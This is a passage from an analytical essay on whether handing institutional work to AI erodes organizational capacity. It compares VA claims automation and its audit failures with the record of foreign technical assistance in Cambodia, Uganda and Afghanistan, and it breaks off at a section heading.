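# Does delegating institutional work to AI hollow out human organizational capacity?

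## What does it mean for an organization to lose capacity?

Governments and firms increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to do work their staff used to do, such as reading applications, drafting decisions and writing software. Delegation here means giving a task to someone or something else while remaining responsible for the result. Organizational capacity is what an organization can reliably do with its own people, routines, records and authority. It differs from what the organization currently delivers, because a contractor, an outside adviser or a machine may do much of that work. Whether outside help erodes capacity is an old question in foreign aid and public contracting, and it now applies to AI as well.

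A benefits office has forty examiners who decide disability claims. The office and its numbers are invented, but most of its features have real counterparts. An examiner reads the file, tracks down missing medical records, decides whether the law entitles the claimant to money, and writes a letter giving the reasons. New examiners start on simple claims beside a senior colleague. After some years, most can handle hard claims, such as those where the doctors disagree or where a toxic exposure counts only if it happened at certain places on certain dates. Twenty-five of the forty can decide such a claim alone.

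Then the office buys an AI system that reads the file and drafts the decision. Examiners review and sign the drafts. Output doubles and waiting times fall. Four years later the office still has forty examiners, but many of the senior ones have retired, and their replacements have never written a decision without a draft. Nine of the forty could now decide a hard claim alone. The office's monthly figures cover claims closed and days waited, so they don't measure this change.

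The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has automated part of its claims work. Its officials told Congress that it processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025 and that average completion time fell 42 percent to 81 days, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* (2026). Software gathers and summarizes the evidence, but a trained employee decides every disability claim, a VA technology official said at a July 2026 hearing reported by FedScoop. The department expects to automate more. Thomas (2026), the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, noted in the testimony *VA Disability Benefits* that the VA believes generative AI will be capable of "preliminary adjudication", which is roughly what the invented office bought. Big Issue's *Warning after DWP reveals how it uses AI to make decisions* describes a tool that helps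 staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions decide applications for a sickness benefit. None of this shows that staff at either department have become less able to decide claims, because speed and volume don't measure that ability.

### Capacity, output and skill

Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) gives useful names to the two things that happen in the invented office. "Masking" is the mistake of reading AI output as proof that the organization has replaced its old capability. "Erosion" is what follows when managers act on that mistake and let hiring, mentoring and review decline. The paper is a conceptual synthesis with no new data, and part of its case rests on studies in which AI-written code needed heavy human repair. That evidence is now dated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that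 by November 2026 models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on a set of coding and optimization tasks. But erosion can happen even when AI output is good, since an office can receive excellent drafts for years and still be unable to write one itself.

Capacity is also more than the sum of individual skills. In VA's traditional process for survivors' claims, different employees gather the evidence and decide the claim, and the employee who implements a decision cannot also authorize it. No single person has to be able to do the whole job, and a good deal of the capacity lies in the handovers. The parts to look for are these:

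- **Skilled people**, including enough who can take the hard cases.
- **Routines**, such as the order of work, the manual and the second signature.
- **Tacit knowledge**, the practical understanding that people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. An examiner may know which hospital's records tend to arrive with pages missing.
- **Records** of past decisions and the reasons for them.
- **A supply of trainees** who are getting the practice that will make them senior.
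- **Authority to act**, meaning the legal power and the practical standing to overrule a draft or switch a system off.

One part of an organization's capacity cannot replace another. VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers military life, found that accuracy on individual medical issues was close to 97 percent in spring 2022 but dipped after the hiring began. VA's spokesman put the low point at 90 percent. Some observers blame the time it takes to train new staff, but a new law had also made the claims harder, so training may not fully explain the drop. In either case, capacity did not grow as much as headcount, and AI had little to do with the difference.

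Authority is the part of organizational capacity that people most easily forget. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. A benefits office can in practice pass on its authority by letting AI drafts go out after only a glance, but it cannot pass on accountability, because a claimant's appeal is against the office.

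### Operate, audit, replace

Asking whether an organization "has capacity" is too vague to settle anything. Three narrower tests do better:

- **Operate:** can it keep the function running, including when the system fails?
- **Audit:** can it judge whether the system's work is right?
- **Replace:** can it change supplier, or take the work back?

An organization can pass one test and fail another, as in the Department of Veterans Affairs' (VA) handling of death benefits. Since May 2020, the department has let software grant some claims by survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The software, which is not generative AI, scans the documents, extracts data, applies fixed rules, and writes both the decision and the letter. If a claim meets every rule, no human is involved. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*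 (2026) examined a year of this work, an estimated 8,100 decisions.

VA did poorly on the audit test. At least 8,000 of the 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. Most of the defects did not change who got paid, because the evidence generally supported the grant. VA OIG found improper payments in at least 2 percent of cases, worth at least $2.7 million. Still, a defect in nearly every case ought to be easy to notice. VA's reviewers worked from a checklist that dealt mainly with whether the software had extracted the data and followed its rules, but the rules themselves were part of the problem. Reviewers of decisions made by people also had to check the summary of evidence and whether the decision was appropriate.

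The same unit looks better on the other two tests. Staff in Philadelphia stay in practice because they decide every claim the software cannot grant, including the difficult cases and all the denials. This does not show that they could absorb another 8,100 claims a year if the software stopped. As for replacement, VA's benefits staff wrote the rules and its technology office wrote the code, so no outside supplier holds the design. This in-house knowledge probably also helped VA respond to the audit failure. VA already had a stricter checklist to copy, and the VA OIG marked its recommendation on equal scrutiny as implemented in July 2026, about sixteen months after it first shared its findings.

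VA staff decide every disability claim, and a specialist reviews three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater every month. But VA gets its evidence-gathering software through a $485 million contract with IBM, so the capacity in doubt is its ability to replace that software. Generative AI would also be harder to audit than fixed rules, because an inspector can read a rule and find the faulty step. Thomas warned that the opacity of generative systems could limit the ability of users, "and even VA", to detect errors.

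The invented office could also fail on operation alone. Suppose three of its nine strong examiners do a decent audit each month by deciding a random sample of claims from scratch, without seeing the drafts, and then comparing the results. Suppose too that the contract lets the office take its data to a rival supplier. If the system then goes down for a month, nine people still cannot do the work of forty. Cancelling the system would not fix this. *AI Debris* (2026), which draws on decades of automation research, points out that organizations often expect the old ability to return once the system is gone, even though the skilled staff and their confidence may be gone too.

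*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) maps the risks of workplace AI agents. The top risk in its "capability erosion" category is that workers no longer question or independently judge what the agent produces, which 1,420 scenarios describe, 17 percent of the total. The paper rates 79 percent of the erosion risks as limited in severity. The number of scenarios doesn't show how often staff stop checking, but it suggests that the audit test deserves as much attention as the more obvious worry about lost manual skill.

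### Substitution, building and ordinary specialization

Outside help is capacity substitution when it replaces the work of an organization's own staff without making them more able to do it. It is capacity building when the organization can do more by itself after the help ends. Donors have often promised capacity building but, according to their critics, paid for capacity substitution.

Neither label fits everything an organization buys in. The claims office does not generate its own electricity or build its own scanners, but nobody thinks it hollow for that. This is ordinary specialization, because the office can tell whether the lights are on, can buy scanners from another supplier, and is responsible for deciding claims rather than for producing power or scanners. The word "specialization" fits less well the closer a task is to what the organization must answer for, and the harder the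 work is to judge or to buy elsewhere.

The same product can support staff judgment or substitute for it. A former VA automation director told The War Horse that gathering and digesting evidence took up about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending, and that making the decision was among the quickest steps. Delegating the gathering could therefore save most of the time and leave the judgment with the staff. It might even build capacity, if raters used the saved hours to work through more hard cases. A planned VA tool, now paused indefinitely, would have been much closer to substitution because it would have proposed the rating itself for a person to approve. But staff who have only ever seen summaries may not notice what evidence software has missed. A former rater said that he often had to find such omissions, and he could do so because he knew what a complete file looked like.

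### Compared with what?

An organization's capacity after adopting AI should be measured against what it would have been without AI, over the same period and under the same pressures. Comparing the office before and after AI would also count losses from other causes. In the invented office, the number of examiners falls from twenty-five to nine, but the senior staff would have retired anyway. Imagine a twin office with the same budget and the same hiring freeze but no AI, where the number falls from twenty-five to fourteen. AI then accounts for five of the sixteen examiners lost, and retirement and the freeze account for the other eleven.

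Real organizations that adopt AI can rarely be compared with an otherwise identical one that didn't. VA's waiting times fell from about five months at the start of 2025 to under three, but the automation arrived alongside those 10,000 new processors and long periods of mandatory overtime. Even the direction of a trend can depend on the starting date. VA's accuracy of about 94 percent in spring 2026 was lower than in 2022 but higher than at the start of 2025.

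The human baseline needs the same care, because people also make errors. The automated death-benefit decisions had defects in nearly every case. In a separate review, the VA OIG estimated that VA staff made at least one error in about 34 percent of the 2024 cases in which they proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's compensation. The two rates cover different cases and different kinds of error, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but the staff errors show that automated decisions shouldn't be compared with error-free human work.

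The demand on agencies also changes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases in which AI has made claims and complaints so easy to file that agencies face a surge. Some German social courts saw their caseload rise 55 percent in 2025 and largely attribute the rise to AI-generated claims. An office that refused to use AI in 2026 would still not return to its 2022 workload. Agencies that adopt AI also tend to be struggling already. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that high caseloads and insufficient resources drive agencies to the technology. Anyone who simply compared adopters with non-adopters would therefore blame AI for some of the weakness that led to its adoption.

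### How much institutions delegate now

In 2025, 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69 percent more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. Nearly 60 percent of uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the origin, which matters for the replacement test. More than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on how the agency manages the risks, which matters for the audit test. Canada's federal register shows more in-house work, with 43.3 percent of systems built in house and 38.1 percent by vendors, but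 *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) notes that only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear on it.

AI use is growing quickly among US firms, but most use it in limited ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper based on a Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that 57 percent of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share using AI rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October. National Academies slides on the same survey show that 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks, not to replace any.

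Most firms report that AI has not changed their headcount so far. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected their headcount over six months. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Firms that use AI across many functions may be an exception. In the Census working paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that such use is associated with falling employment, though the association does not establish a cause. Stable headcount is weak reassurance in any case, since the invented office lost capacity while keeping all forty of its examiners.

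The amount of work institutions could delegate to AI has grown faster than the amount they do delegate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. That same autumn, an information-technology official at the US Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants agents to do the work "and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Officials elsewhere disagreed, including an adviser at Customs and Border Protection.

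An agent with a 27-hour horizon may still be unable to take over some three-day office jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its test tasks are self-contained, and that the human times are best read as those of a new hire or freelancer with little prior context. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. For now, experienced staff hold most of that context, and they are the people the claims office was not replacing.

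## Did technical assistance build local capacity or replace it?

Governments in poor countries had outsiders doing parts of their work long before AI could. Much of this help was technical assistance, which is aid in the form of expertise, such as advisers, consultants, seconded staff and training, instead of money. Donors said they also wanted more capable staff, while an office that buys AI drafts mostly wants faster decisions, so technical assistance is a fairly generous test of whether outside help can leave an organization stronger. The results were mixed. Individual officials usually learned something, but their departments often could not keep them or pay them enough to use it.

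### The adviser and the counterpart

International technical assistance began in the 1940s, with the founding of the United Nations and President Truman's Point Four programme of 1949. *Understanding and Using Smart Technical Assistance* (Whaites, 2025), a guide from Britain's Foreign Office, traces it to a belief that gaps in equipment and skills held poor countries back. An adviser from a richer country was meant to fill the gap while teaching a local official, known as the counterpart, to do the job properly. The counterpart would then have the skills to take over when the adviser went home.

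Training a local counterpart works only if the counterpart is suitable and has time to learn, and the adviser teaches. The counterpart then has to stay, in a department that pays a living wage and has a use for the new skill. Even then, only one official has learned a job, and the department's routines and authority are largely unchanged.

Nastase, Rajan and colleagues (2021) wrote *Technical assistance* while working at a consultancy that supplies advisers and a foundation that funds them. They say that foreign advisers in the early programmes gradually took over core work that officials were supposed to do.

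In one of the closest studies of the model, *Technical Assistance and Capacity Development in an Aid-dependent Economy* (2000), Godfrey, Chan and colleagues asked whether assistance to Cambodia was developing "the capacity to replace itself". In 1998 and 1999 they interviewed the heads of 32 donor agencies, 11 senior officials, and the team leaders, counterparts and local staff of a sample of 50 projects. They also traced 49 former counterparts from the agriculture ministry and studied three institutions in detail. Cambodia was an extreme case. The destruction of 1975 to 1979 had left it very short of trained people, and in 1998 technical assistance cost $231 million, more than the government raised in taxes.

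### Doing the job instead of teaching it

Foreign advisers often did the work themselves. One senior Cambodian official compared the typical department to a pyramid with a top and a base but no middle, because mid-level officials had to work elsewhere to survive unless a project topped up their pay. A minister with a deadline therefore turned to the foreign expert, who could draft the law or write the speech in English or French. When Godfrey and colleagues asked agency heads and officials whether the government wanted advisers to do the work or develop capacity, only 19 percent said mainly capacity development, while 54 percent said "a bit of both".

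There is a serious case for advisers doing the work themselves. Godfrey and colleagues quote an experienced adviser who argued that direct advice now can be more valuable than better-rooted advice later, given what is lost by waiting. They reply that the gains will not last without local capacity. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the task will recur. Cambodia needed help preparing to join the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which a country does once, but it has to write a budget every year.

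An adviser also has little to gain from becoming unnecessary. According to Whaites, critics say that advisers who pass on their skills remove the need for their own posts, and that a whole industry depends on more such work. Nastase and colleagues add that if an aid organization's appraisals reward staff for winning business, staff will expand their portfolios whatever the results. The incentive exists, but there is little evidence about how far advisers acted on it. Several team leaders in Cambodia said their aim was to replace themselves, and 72 percent claimed to spend more than half their time developing counterparts' skills. These are the leaders' own accounts of their work, and they are hard to reconcile with what the agency heads described.

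The researchers found few finished projects, because donors usually found a way to add another phase. One team leader said that his agency considered the first phase a success, but that the need for a second showed it had failed. Yet a long project doesn't prove self-interest, and many respondents thought that building capacity took at least ten years. Counterparts also had reasons to keep the adviser. Whaites warns that a counterpart who has come to depend on the help may exaggerate its benefits.

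The way donors measured success made all this easier to miss. Whaites notes that they often relied on whether trainees valued a session or whether a new strategy existed, and may not have tested staff before and after. A finished strategy doesn't show who could write the next one. A team leader in Cambodia complained that his organization judged experts on outputs rather than capacity. Another wanted his project to leave useful documents in Khmer, because too many left only "shelves full of large documents in English or French". Donors had a reason to count documents, since they have to show their own taxpayers results. But Nastase and colleagues point out that the label "capacity building" covered both programmes that coached managers and ones that delivered health services in the government's place.

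### The pull of project pay

Projects in Cambodia paid their government counterparts extra because otherwise little got done. The counterparts in the sample earned an average of $18 a month from the government, and most also received a project supplement averaging $194. A Japanese project manager admitted that supplements worked against sustainability but said that projects did not work without them. An Australian adviser objected that supplements paid people, in dollars, to do their normal jobs and cushioned the middle class against the government's failure to raise revenue and salaries. Both were probably right, because a supplement that makes sense for one project does damage when most projects pay one.

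Refusing to pay supplements did not solve the problem. Some projects paid people to attend training instead, and some trainees then seemed more interested in the money than in learning. Another project paid for translations and found that the government would rather have it translate documents than arrange unpaid English courses. Paying for translations therefore discouraged people from learning the English that would have made the payments unnecessary.

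Godfrey and colleagues roughly estimated that projects spent between $6 million and $22 million a year on salary supplements, equal to 15 to 53 percent of the civil service wage bill. Even the lower figure would have been enough to pay about 5,000 key officials another $100 a month. Donors were therefore already spending enough to help keep a core of civil servants in government jobs, but they spent it project by project. Other staff left government to work for the projects. More than half of the Cambodian project employees interviewed had come straight from a government job, though the sample was only 27 people.

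Nagawa (2026), in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, examined how payments from donor projects affect officials who stay in government. The study combines 64 interviews in Uganda with a 2023 survey of 559 mid-level officials in six ministries. A mid-level official there earns about $370 a month but can receive $650 for a single night abroad on a donor project. One official reported choosing a project meeting over a department meeting when the two clash "because it is the one which has money". Another pointed to deadlines, explaining that donors withdraw their funding when the time is up, whereas the ministry can plan its own work again for the next year.

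Nagawa ran an experiment to separate the effect of pay from everything else. Each official saw pairs of imaginary projects that varied at random in their funder, their annual allowance, how easily officials could change them, and who had set their priorities. Compared with no allowance, $10,000 a year raised the chance that an official would choose a project by 28 percentage points. Being able to change the project easily, rather than not at all, raised the chance by 31 points, and having a say in the priorities raised it by 23 or 24. Other things equal, officials also preferred funding from their own government to funding from the American or Chinese aid agencies.

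The results changed when Nagawa asked officials how much extra time they would give their chosen project each day and how much they would take from their regular duties. A say in priorities and the freedom to make changes had no detectable effect on either answer. When offered a $10,000 allowance, officials said they would give the project more hours and take more time from their regular duties.

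Terry (2026), in a policy brief also titled *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, reports that higher allowances reduce the hours officials give to regular duties, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. It measured officials' stated intentions about hypothetical projects, and the effect was statistically significant only at $10,000, more than twice a mid-level official's annual salary. Smaller allowances were also associated with fewer stated hours, but chance could explain those results. Unlike most research on aid, the experiment varied the allowance at random, so donors' choice of ministries cannot explain the effect.

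In Nagawa's second experiment, on imaginary departments, officials preferred a department where everyone worked on donor projects to one where nobody did, by 23 points. But easy coordination with colleagues raised a department's appeal by 43 points, and equal allowances for equally qualified colleagues raised it by 19. Nearly half of those surveyed said that donor money increases inequality between colleagues, and interviewees described staff working toward different goals. Officials are drawn to the money even though it tends to damage the teamwork they value more.

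### Offices beside the ministry

Some donors responded to weak ministries by creating parallel units, which are project offices that a donor or contractor sets up beside the regular department, with their own staff, pay and rules. In Cambodia, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank always created such units. Their reasons were understandable, since government structures were fragile, spending needed monitoring, and some projects involved several ministries. But what staff learn in a separate office may never reach the department. One team leader predicted that projects with their own units would leave nothing behind when they ended. Edward Jaycox, a World Bank vice-president, had already said in 1993 that the Bank's units were not working and undermined the ministries they were meant to serve.

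Godfrey and colleagues counted a project as well placed to build capacity if its owners included the government or a local organization and its work ran through normal government structures or a local organization. Only 29 of the 50 projects qualified. These criteria cover how a project was set up, so the count doesn't measure what anyone learned.

A United Nations-funded education project from 1995 to 1998 shows what the better arrangement could do. The outside team worked from two small offices inside the ministry. The project chose officials on merit and trained them for a year. The officials then wrote seven training modules in English and Khmer, and a nationwide programme began for 125 officials from 20 provinces. The outside team's ministry counterparts ran the activities and took the credit. The researchers judged that the ministry had the technical ability to continue the work, but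 doubted that it had the money.

Government control also depended on whether the money was a loan or a grant. Most officials and donors said that the government had at most some role in choosing project personnel, and interviewees could recall only three cases in which government pressure had removed an unsatisfactory adviser. In the 50-project sample, the government had dismissed one team leader, with four days' notice, on a project funded by a loan. A government that must repay the money has more standing and more reason to complain. Under grant aid, governments often did poorly on the replacement test because they could not easily change a supplier they had not hired.

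### Copying the form of a capable agency

A ministry can acquire the visible parts of a capable agency without the ability they are supposed to provide. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this "isomorphic mimicry", and they call the resulting condition a "capability trap". Nastase and colleagues describe governments in this trap as continuing to adopt reforms, partly to keep outside money and legitimacy flowing, while the work itself doesn't improve. A donor can quickly check whether a new law, organization chart or manual exists, but finding out whether officials now do anything differently takes much longer, so a government can get the next round of support just by producing the document.

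Cambodia's school of administration followed a French model in which such a school is the only way into the civil service. Cambodia had other ways in, so the school's graduates had "nowhere to go", as one adviser put it. The country's administrative reform looks even more like a capability trap. A $3.5 million United Nations project supported the reform from 1995 to 1998 but produced meagre results, partly because donors never secured real commitment from the government. The government's 1999 plan bore a "striking resemblance" to the one that had failed.

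These cases illustrate the idea but don't show how common the problem is. Copying can also be worthwhile, since an organization may adopt a form first and learn to use it later. But a form is empty if no one can do the work it implies, as when a human reviewer must sign off on a draft they cannot judge.

### What the counterparts learned, and where they went

Individuals in Cambodia did learn, by their own account, though the researchers did not test their skills. Among current counterparts, 84 percent said they had gained management skills and 78 percent said they had gained professional or technical skills. Of 56 former counterparts still working in ministries, 47 said they were using what they had learned, though most had moved to another department. At an agricultural college, one of the three institutions studied, the advisers rated the help more highly than the teachers who received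 it. For practical experience, the advisers' average rating was 4.2 out of 5, and the teachers' was 3.3.

Departments fared worse than individuals. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that most former counterparts had either left government or become part-time employees, but 34 of the 49 they traced in the agriculture ministry still worked there. Among the 25 whose projects had ended by 1996, only 12 remained, and 11 had gone to international agencies or non-governmental organizations. Among the 24 whose projects ended later, 22 remained. The researchers think more of this group stayed because political trouble in 1997 had shrunk the market for aid jobs. They may therefore have stayed only because they couldn't find better work.

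The claim about part-time work rests mainly on earnings. Former counterparts who had not found another project received an average of $14 a month from the government and $111 from other sources. Nobody recorded their hours, but the inference is reasonable because hardly anyone could live on $14 a month. At the National Institute of Statistics, staff without a project supplement could afford to be in the office for only a few hours in the mornings. In a separate study of officials who had returned from degrees in Australia, only 43 percent said they worked full-time for their ministries.

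The training often succeeded, but the ministry still had fewer hours of skilled work than the donor had paid for. Godfrey and colleagues note that Cambodia's economy still gains the skill when a trained official leaves, but donors presumably had not meant to train officials for jobs outside government.

The statistics institute had much of the skill it needed to operate, but not the money. Its managers were confident that their staff could collect data without foreign help, as they already did for the consumer price index, though the staff still needed help with analysis and with reports in English. Almost every other survey depended on donors, and a deputy director expected the institute's work to stop without further assistance or a government budget.

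American support for the National Institute of Management effectively ended after the fighting of July 1997, and by late 1999 the institute was covering its whole budget from course fees. It paid its staff about $900 a month on average, which was enough to keep them. But because it paid them by the hour, they taught for five to eight hours a day and had no time to revise their material or follow new developments. The institute could stay open this way while its courses slowly got worse.

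The poor pay that undid the projects' training existed before the projects began, when the former counterparts earned only $23 a month from the government and already relied on outside work. Godfrey and colleagues argue, however, that aid reduced the pressure on the government to collect more revenue and raise salaries, because so many senior and middle-level officials were living on supplements. If so, aid helped cause the weakness in government that it failed to fix. Their study has no comparable Cambodia without aid, so it cannot show how much low pay and aid each contributed to that weakness.

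### Work that officials say they could do themselves

The Center for Global Development's *Rethinking Technical Assistance* reports on a more recent survey, conducted in 2019 and 2020, of more than 900 officials in the Central African Republic, Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria. Of the units surveyed, 85 percent received technical assistance, alone or alongside direct funding. Outside experts helped with reforms, but they also did routine work. In Ethiopia, about one unit in four used them for routine assignments always or most of the time.

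Nearly half of the officials thought their own organization could do much of the experts' work, and only one in ten thought it could do none. The answers varied widely by country. More than half of respondents in Nigeria, Ghana and Ethiopia thought their own staff could do most of the work, compared with fewer than 9 percent in the Central African Republic, a fragile state with far less administrative capacity. In a statistical analysis of 750 responses, Nigerian officials were about eight times as likely as those in the Central African Republic to give that answer.

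The survey gives some support to the view that outside experts are redundant in Nigeria and indispensable in the Central African Republic, but it measured opinions. Officials may be protecting their own role or may not know what a consultant does. Staff may also have the skill for a task but not the time, which makes hiring a consultant reasonable. If the Nigerian officials are right, their ministries still have capacity that they aren't using, although people who stop doing a job may eventually forget how to do it.

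The answers from the Central African Republic are just as easy to over-interpret. If hardly anyone there can do the experts' work, sending the experts home would leave it undone, and substitution is better than nothing. But the survey doesn't show whether local staff are learning from the experts or will need them just as much in ten years, because officials would say they need the experts both at the start of a successful programme and after decades of an unsuccessful one.

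### Do many donors make for worse bureaucracies?

If projects compete for officials, a country with many donors should suffer more than a country with few. Knack and Rahman (2004), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, modelled a donor deciding how many government administrators to hire for its own projects. Each hire helps the donor but leaves the government, and the projects that rely on it, with fewer good people. A donor that pays for a large share of a country's other projects bears more of that damage, so it hires fewer administrators than a small donor, whose hiring mostly harms others.

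Knack and Rahman then compared aid-receiving countries between 1982 and 2001, using an index of bureaucratic quality. Quality tended to decline where many donors each gave a small share of the aid. It also tended to decline where less of the aid came from multilateral agencies such as the World Bank. Knack and Rahman assumed that these agencies care more about the success of other donors' projects. The pattern fits the model, and Cambodia's projects did hire from ministries much as it predicts. But the comparison across countries didn't measure hiring, so it shows only an association between the spread of aid and the index.

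Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa re-examined the question in *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness* and found no general harm to bureaucratic quality. They also showed how much the results depend on the measure of fragmentation. They used four: the chance that two random dollars of aid come from the same donor, the share given by the three largest donors, the number of donors, and the number of small donors that together give less than a tenth of the aid.

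These measures can rank the same countries in opposite orders. Suppose one country gets 60 percent of its aid from a single donor and 2 percent from each of twenty others, while a second gets 20 percent from each of five. The first is far more fragmented by a simple count, with 21 donors. But two aid dollars picked at random come from the same donor 37 percent of the time in the first country and only 20 percent of the time in the second, so the second is more fragmented by that measure. A ministry in the first country may have more reports to file, while one in the second has no lead donor to set a common standard. A finding about one kind of fragmentation may not hold for the other.

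Dreher and colleagues found no evidence that having more donors hurts recipient countries. Countries without a lead donor tended to have slower economic growth, but not worse bureaucracy or lower school enrolment. More fragmented aid was associated with higher enrolment. The harms tended to be larger and the benefits smaller in countries that started with little administrative capacity, and this was also true of the effects on bureaucratic quality.

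That last result makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Hiring away ten good administrators matters much more to a government that has fifty than to one that has five thousand. Knack and Rahman may have described a real mechanism that matters mainly in the weakest states, and the Cambodian evidence comes from one of them. Dreher and colleagues also compared Vietnam with Burkina Faso. Only the Vietnamese officials said that having many donors was useful, partly because learning to deal with them later helped in negotiations over trade and foreign investment.

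Causation can also run in the other direction, since donors send advisers where governments are already weak, much as struggling agencies turn to AI. Tracking change over time, as Knack and Rahman did, only partly solves this problem, because a country in crisis may lose its best officials and attract many new donors in the same few years.

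## What was left when outside support ended?

It is hard to tell how much of a ministry's output depends on advisers while they are still working there. Their departure is more revealing, because the work then either continues or stops. But departing donors usually withdraw money, skilled people and equipment at the same time, so a failure afterwards does not prove that local staff had learned too little.

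### An army without its contractors

Over two decades the United States allocated nearly $90 billion to build an Afghan army, air force and police that could defend the country alone. In August 2021 those forces collapsed, and the Taliban captured 33 of the 34 provinces within ten days. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction (SIGAR), attributes much of the forces' weakness to jobs that Americans had kept doing themselves. The Pentagon disputed some of the conclusions and denied the investigators access to its staff. Much of the detail therefore comes from former Afghan officials and retired American officers, who may have wanted to shift the blame.

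American commanders had to win battles and teach Afghans to win them. US troops were far better at fighting, so they often led missions or supplied what the Afghans lacked, including air strikes, medical evacuation, transport and intelligence. This made sense in the short term, but it gave Afghan units less practice. As the retired general John Nicholson put it, "Maybe the coaches became the players." Advisers also usually went home after six to twelve months, though they could need three of those months to form a good working relationship with their counterparts.

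American decisions sometimes made Afghans' existing skills less useful. Afghan mechanics could do most of the maintenance on the Soviet-made Mi-17 helicopter, and in 2017 the air force's advisers expected them to do all of it by 2019. But the Pentagon was already replacing the Mi-17 with the more complex American Black Hawk, because Russia had annexed Crimea and Russian parts were hard to get. The switch pushed the air force's expected date of self-sufficiency back to at least 2030. In December 2020 Afghans were doing at most 40 percent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft.

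The United States withdrew its on-site maintenance contractors in May 2021. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months. Taliban pressure on the roads had forced the army to rely on aircraft to deliver ammunition and food and to evacuate the wounded, so losing the mechanics soon left soldiers short of ammunition.

SIGAR calls the Pentagon's comparison with the United States, which also uses contractors to maintain its aircraft, faulty because the Americans relied on American contractors and the Afghans on foreign ones. Control over the contractors probably mattered more than their nationality. Washington had promised the Taliban that it would remove them, in an agreement to which the Afghan government was not a party. The air force could not operate without the contractors, and Kabul would also have struggled to replace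 them. The retired general David Barno thought that contractors could not sustain themselves there without foreign troops on the ground.

Several former Afghan officials said they did not know what was in their own supply depots. American-funded contractors ran the inventory software and restricted access to it because the United States feared that corrupt officials would misuse the data. Units in the field kept paper records that nobody had linked to the software. When the contractors left, according to these officials, Afghans had almost no way to see the inventory. The fear of corruption was reasonable, since SIGAR estimates that fuel theft alone cost at least $154 million. But restricting access meant that the army could not manage its supplies without the contractors.

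### Independent with advisors

The measures of progress hid much of this dependence. Between 2010 and 2013 the coalition rated Afghan units with a tool whose grades kept changing. By October 2010 it had renamed the lowest grade from "ineffective" to "established". By August 2011 the highest grade was "independent with advisors", so a unit could get the top grade while still relying on advisors. An earlier rating system had given Afghan units a reason not to improve, because a better grade meant losing coalition support.

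Later figures for "independent" operations had a similar flaw. An official close to President Ashraf Ghani said that when the army reported doing 95 percent of its operations independently, Ghani thought this included supply and intelligence. It meant only that Afghans were leading the fighting. By July 2020, the commandos, Afghanistan's best troops, carried out almost all their missions independently. But their total number of missions had fallen by about half in a year because joint missions had nearly disappeared. The number of independent missions had stayed roughly the same.

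The commandos also show that training could succeed. US special forces gave them a demanding 16-week course, then lived and fought beside them, and the commandos became the most effective units in the army. Another well-regarded programme trained Afghan pilots and mechanics in the US state of Georgia for 15 to 30 months. Yet even the commandos carried only enough supplies for 72 hours. When the rest of the army began using them to hold threatened checkpoints for longer than that, they ran short, as other units did.

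Missing skills cannot explain the whole collapse, however. The Taliban took most districts through negotiated surrenders. Their February 2020 agreement with the United States convinced many soldiers that the government side had lost, and led to the release of 5,000 Taliban prisoners. American air strikes fell by 78 percent that year. Many soldiers and police had gone unpaid for months. Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists, and few Afghans wanted to die for a government they saw as corrupt. A fully self-sufficient army might still have refused to fight for it. But these causes are hard to separate from dependence, since soldiers who have run out of food and bullets have a good reason to accept amnesty.

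An earlier, smaller test came after the coalition ended its combat mission in December 2014. The following year, the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz and an Afghan army corps collapsed in the south. The United States sent special forces and air support to recover the territory, and it intervened again at Ghazni in 2018. The rescues protected the cities, but Thomas Barfield, an expert on Afghanistan, thinks they led President Ghani to believe that the Americans would always step in. His government made little preparation for a future without them.

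### What stopped working in 2025

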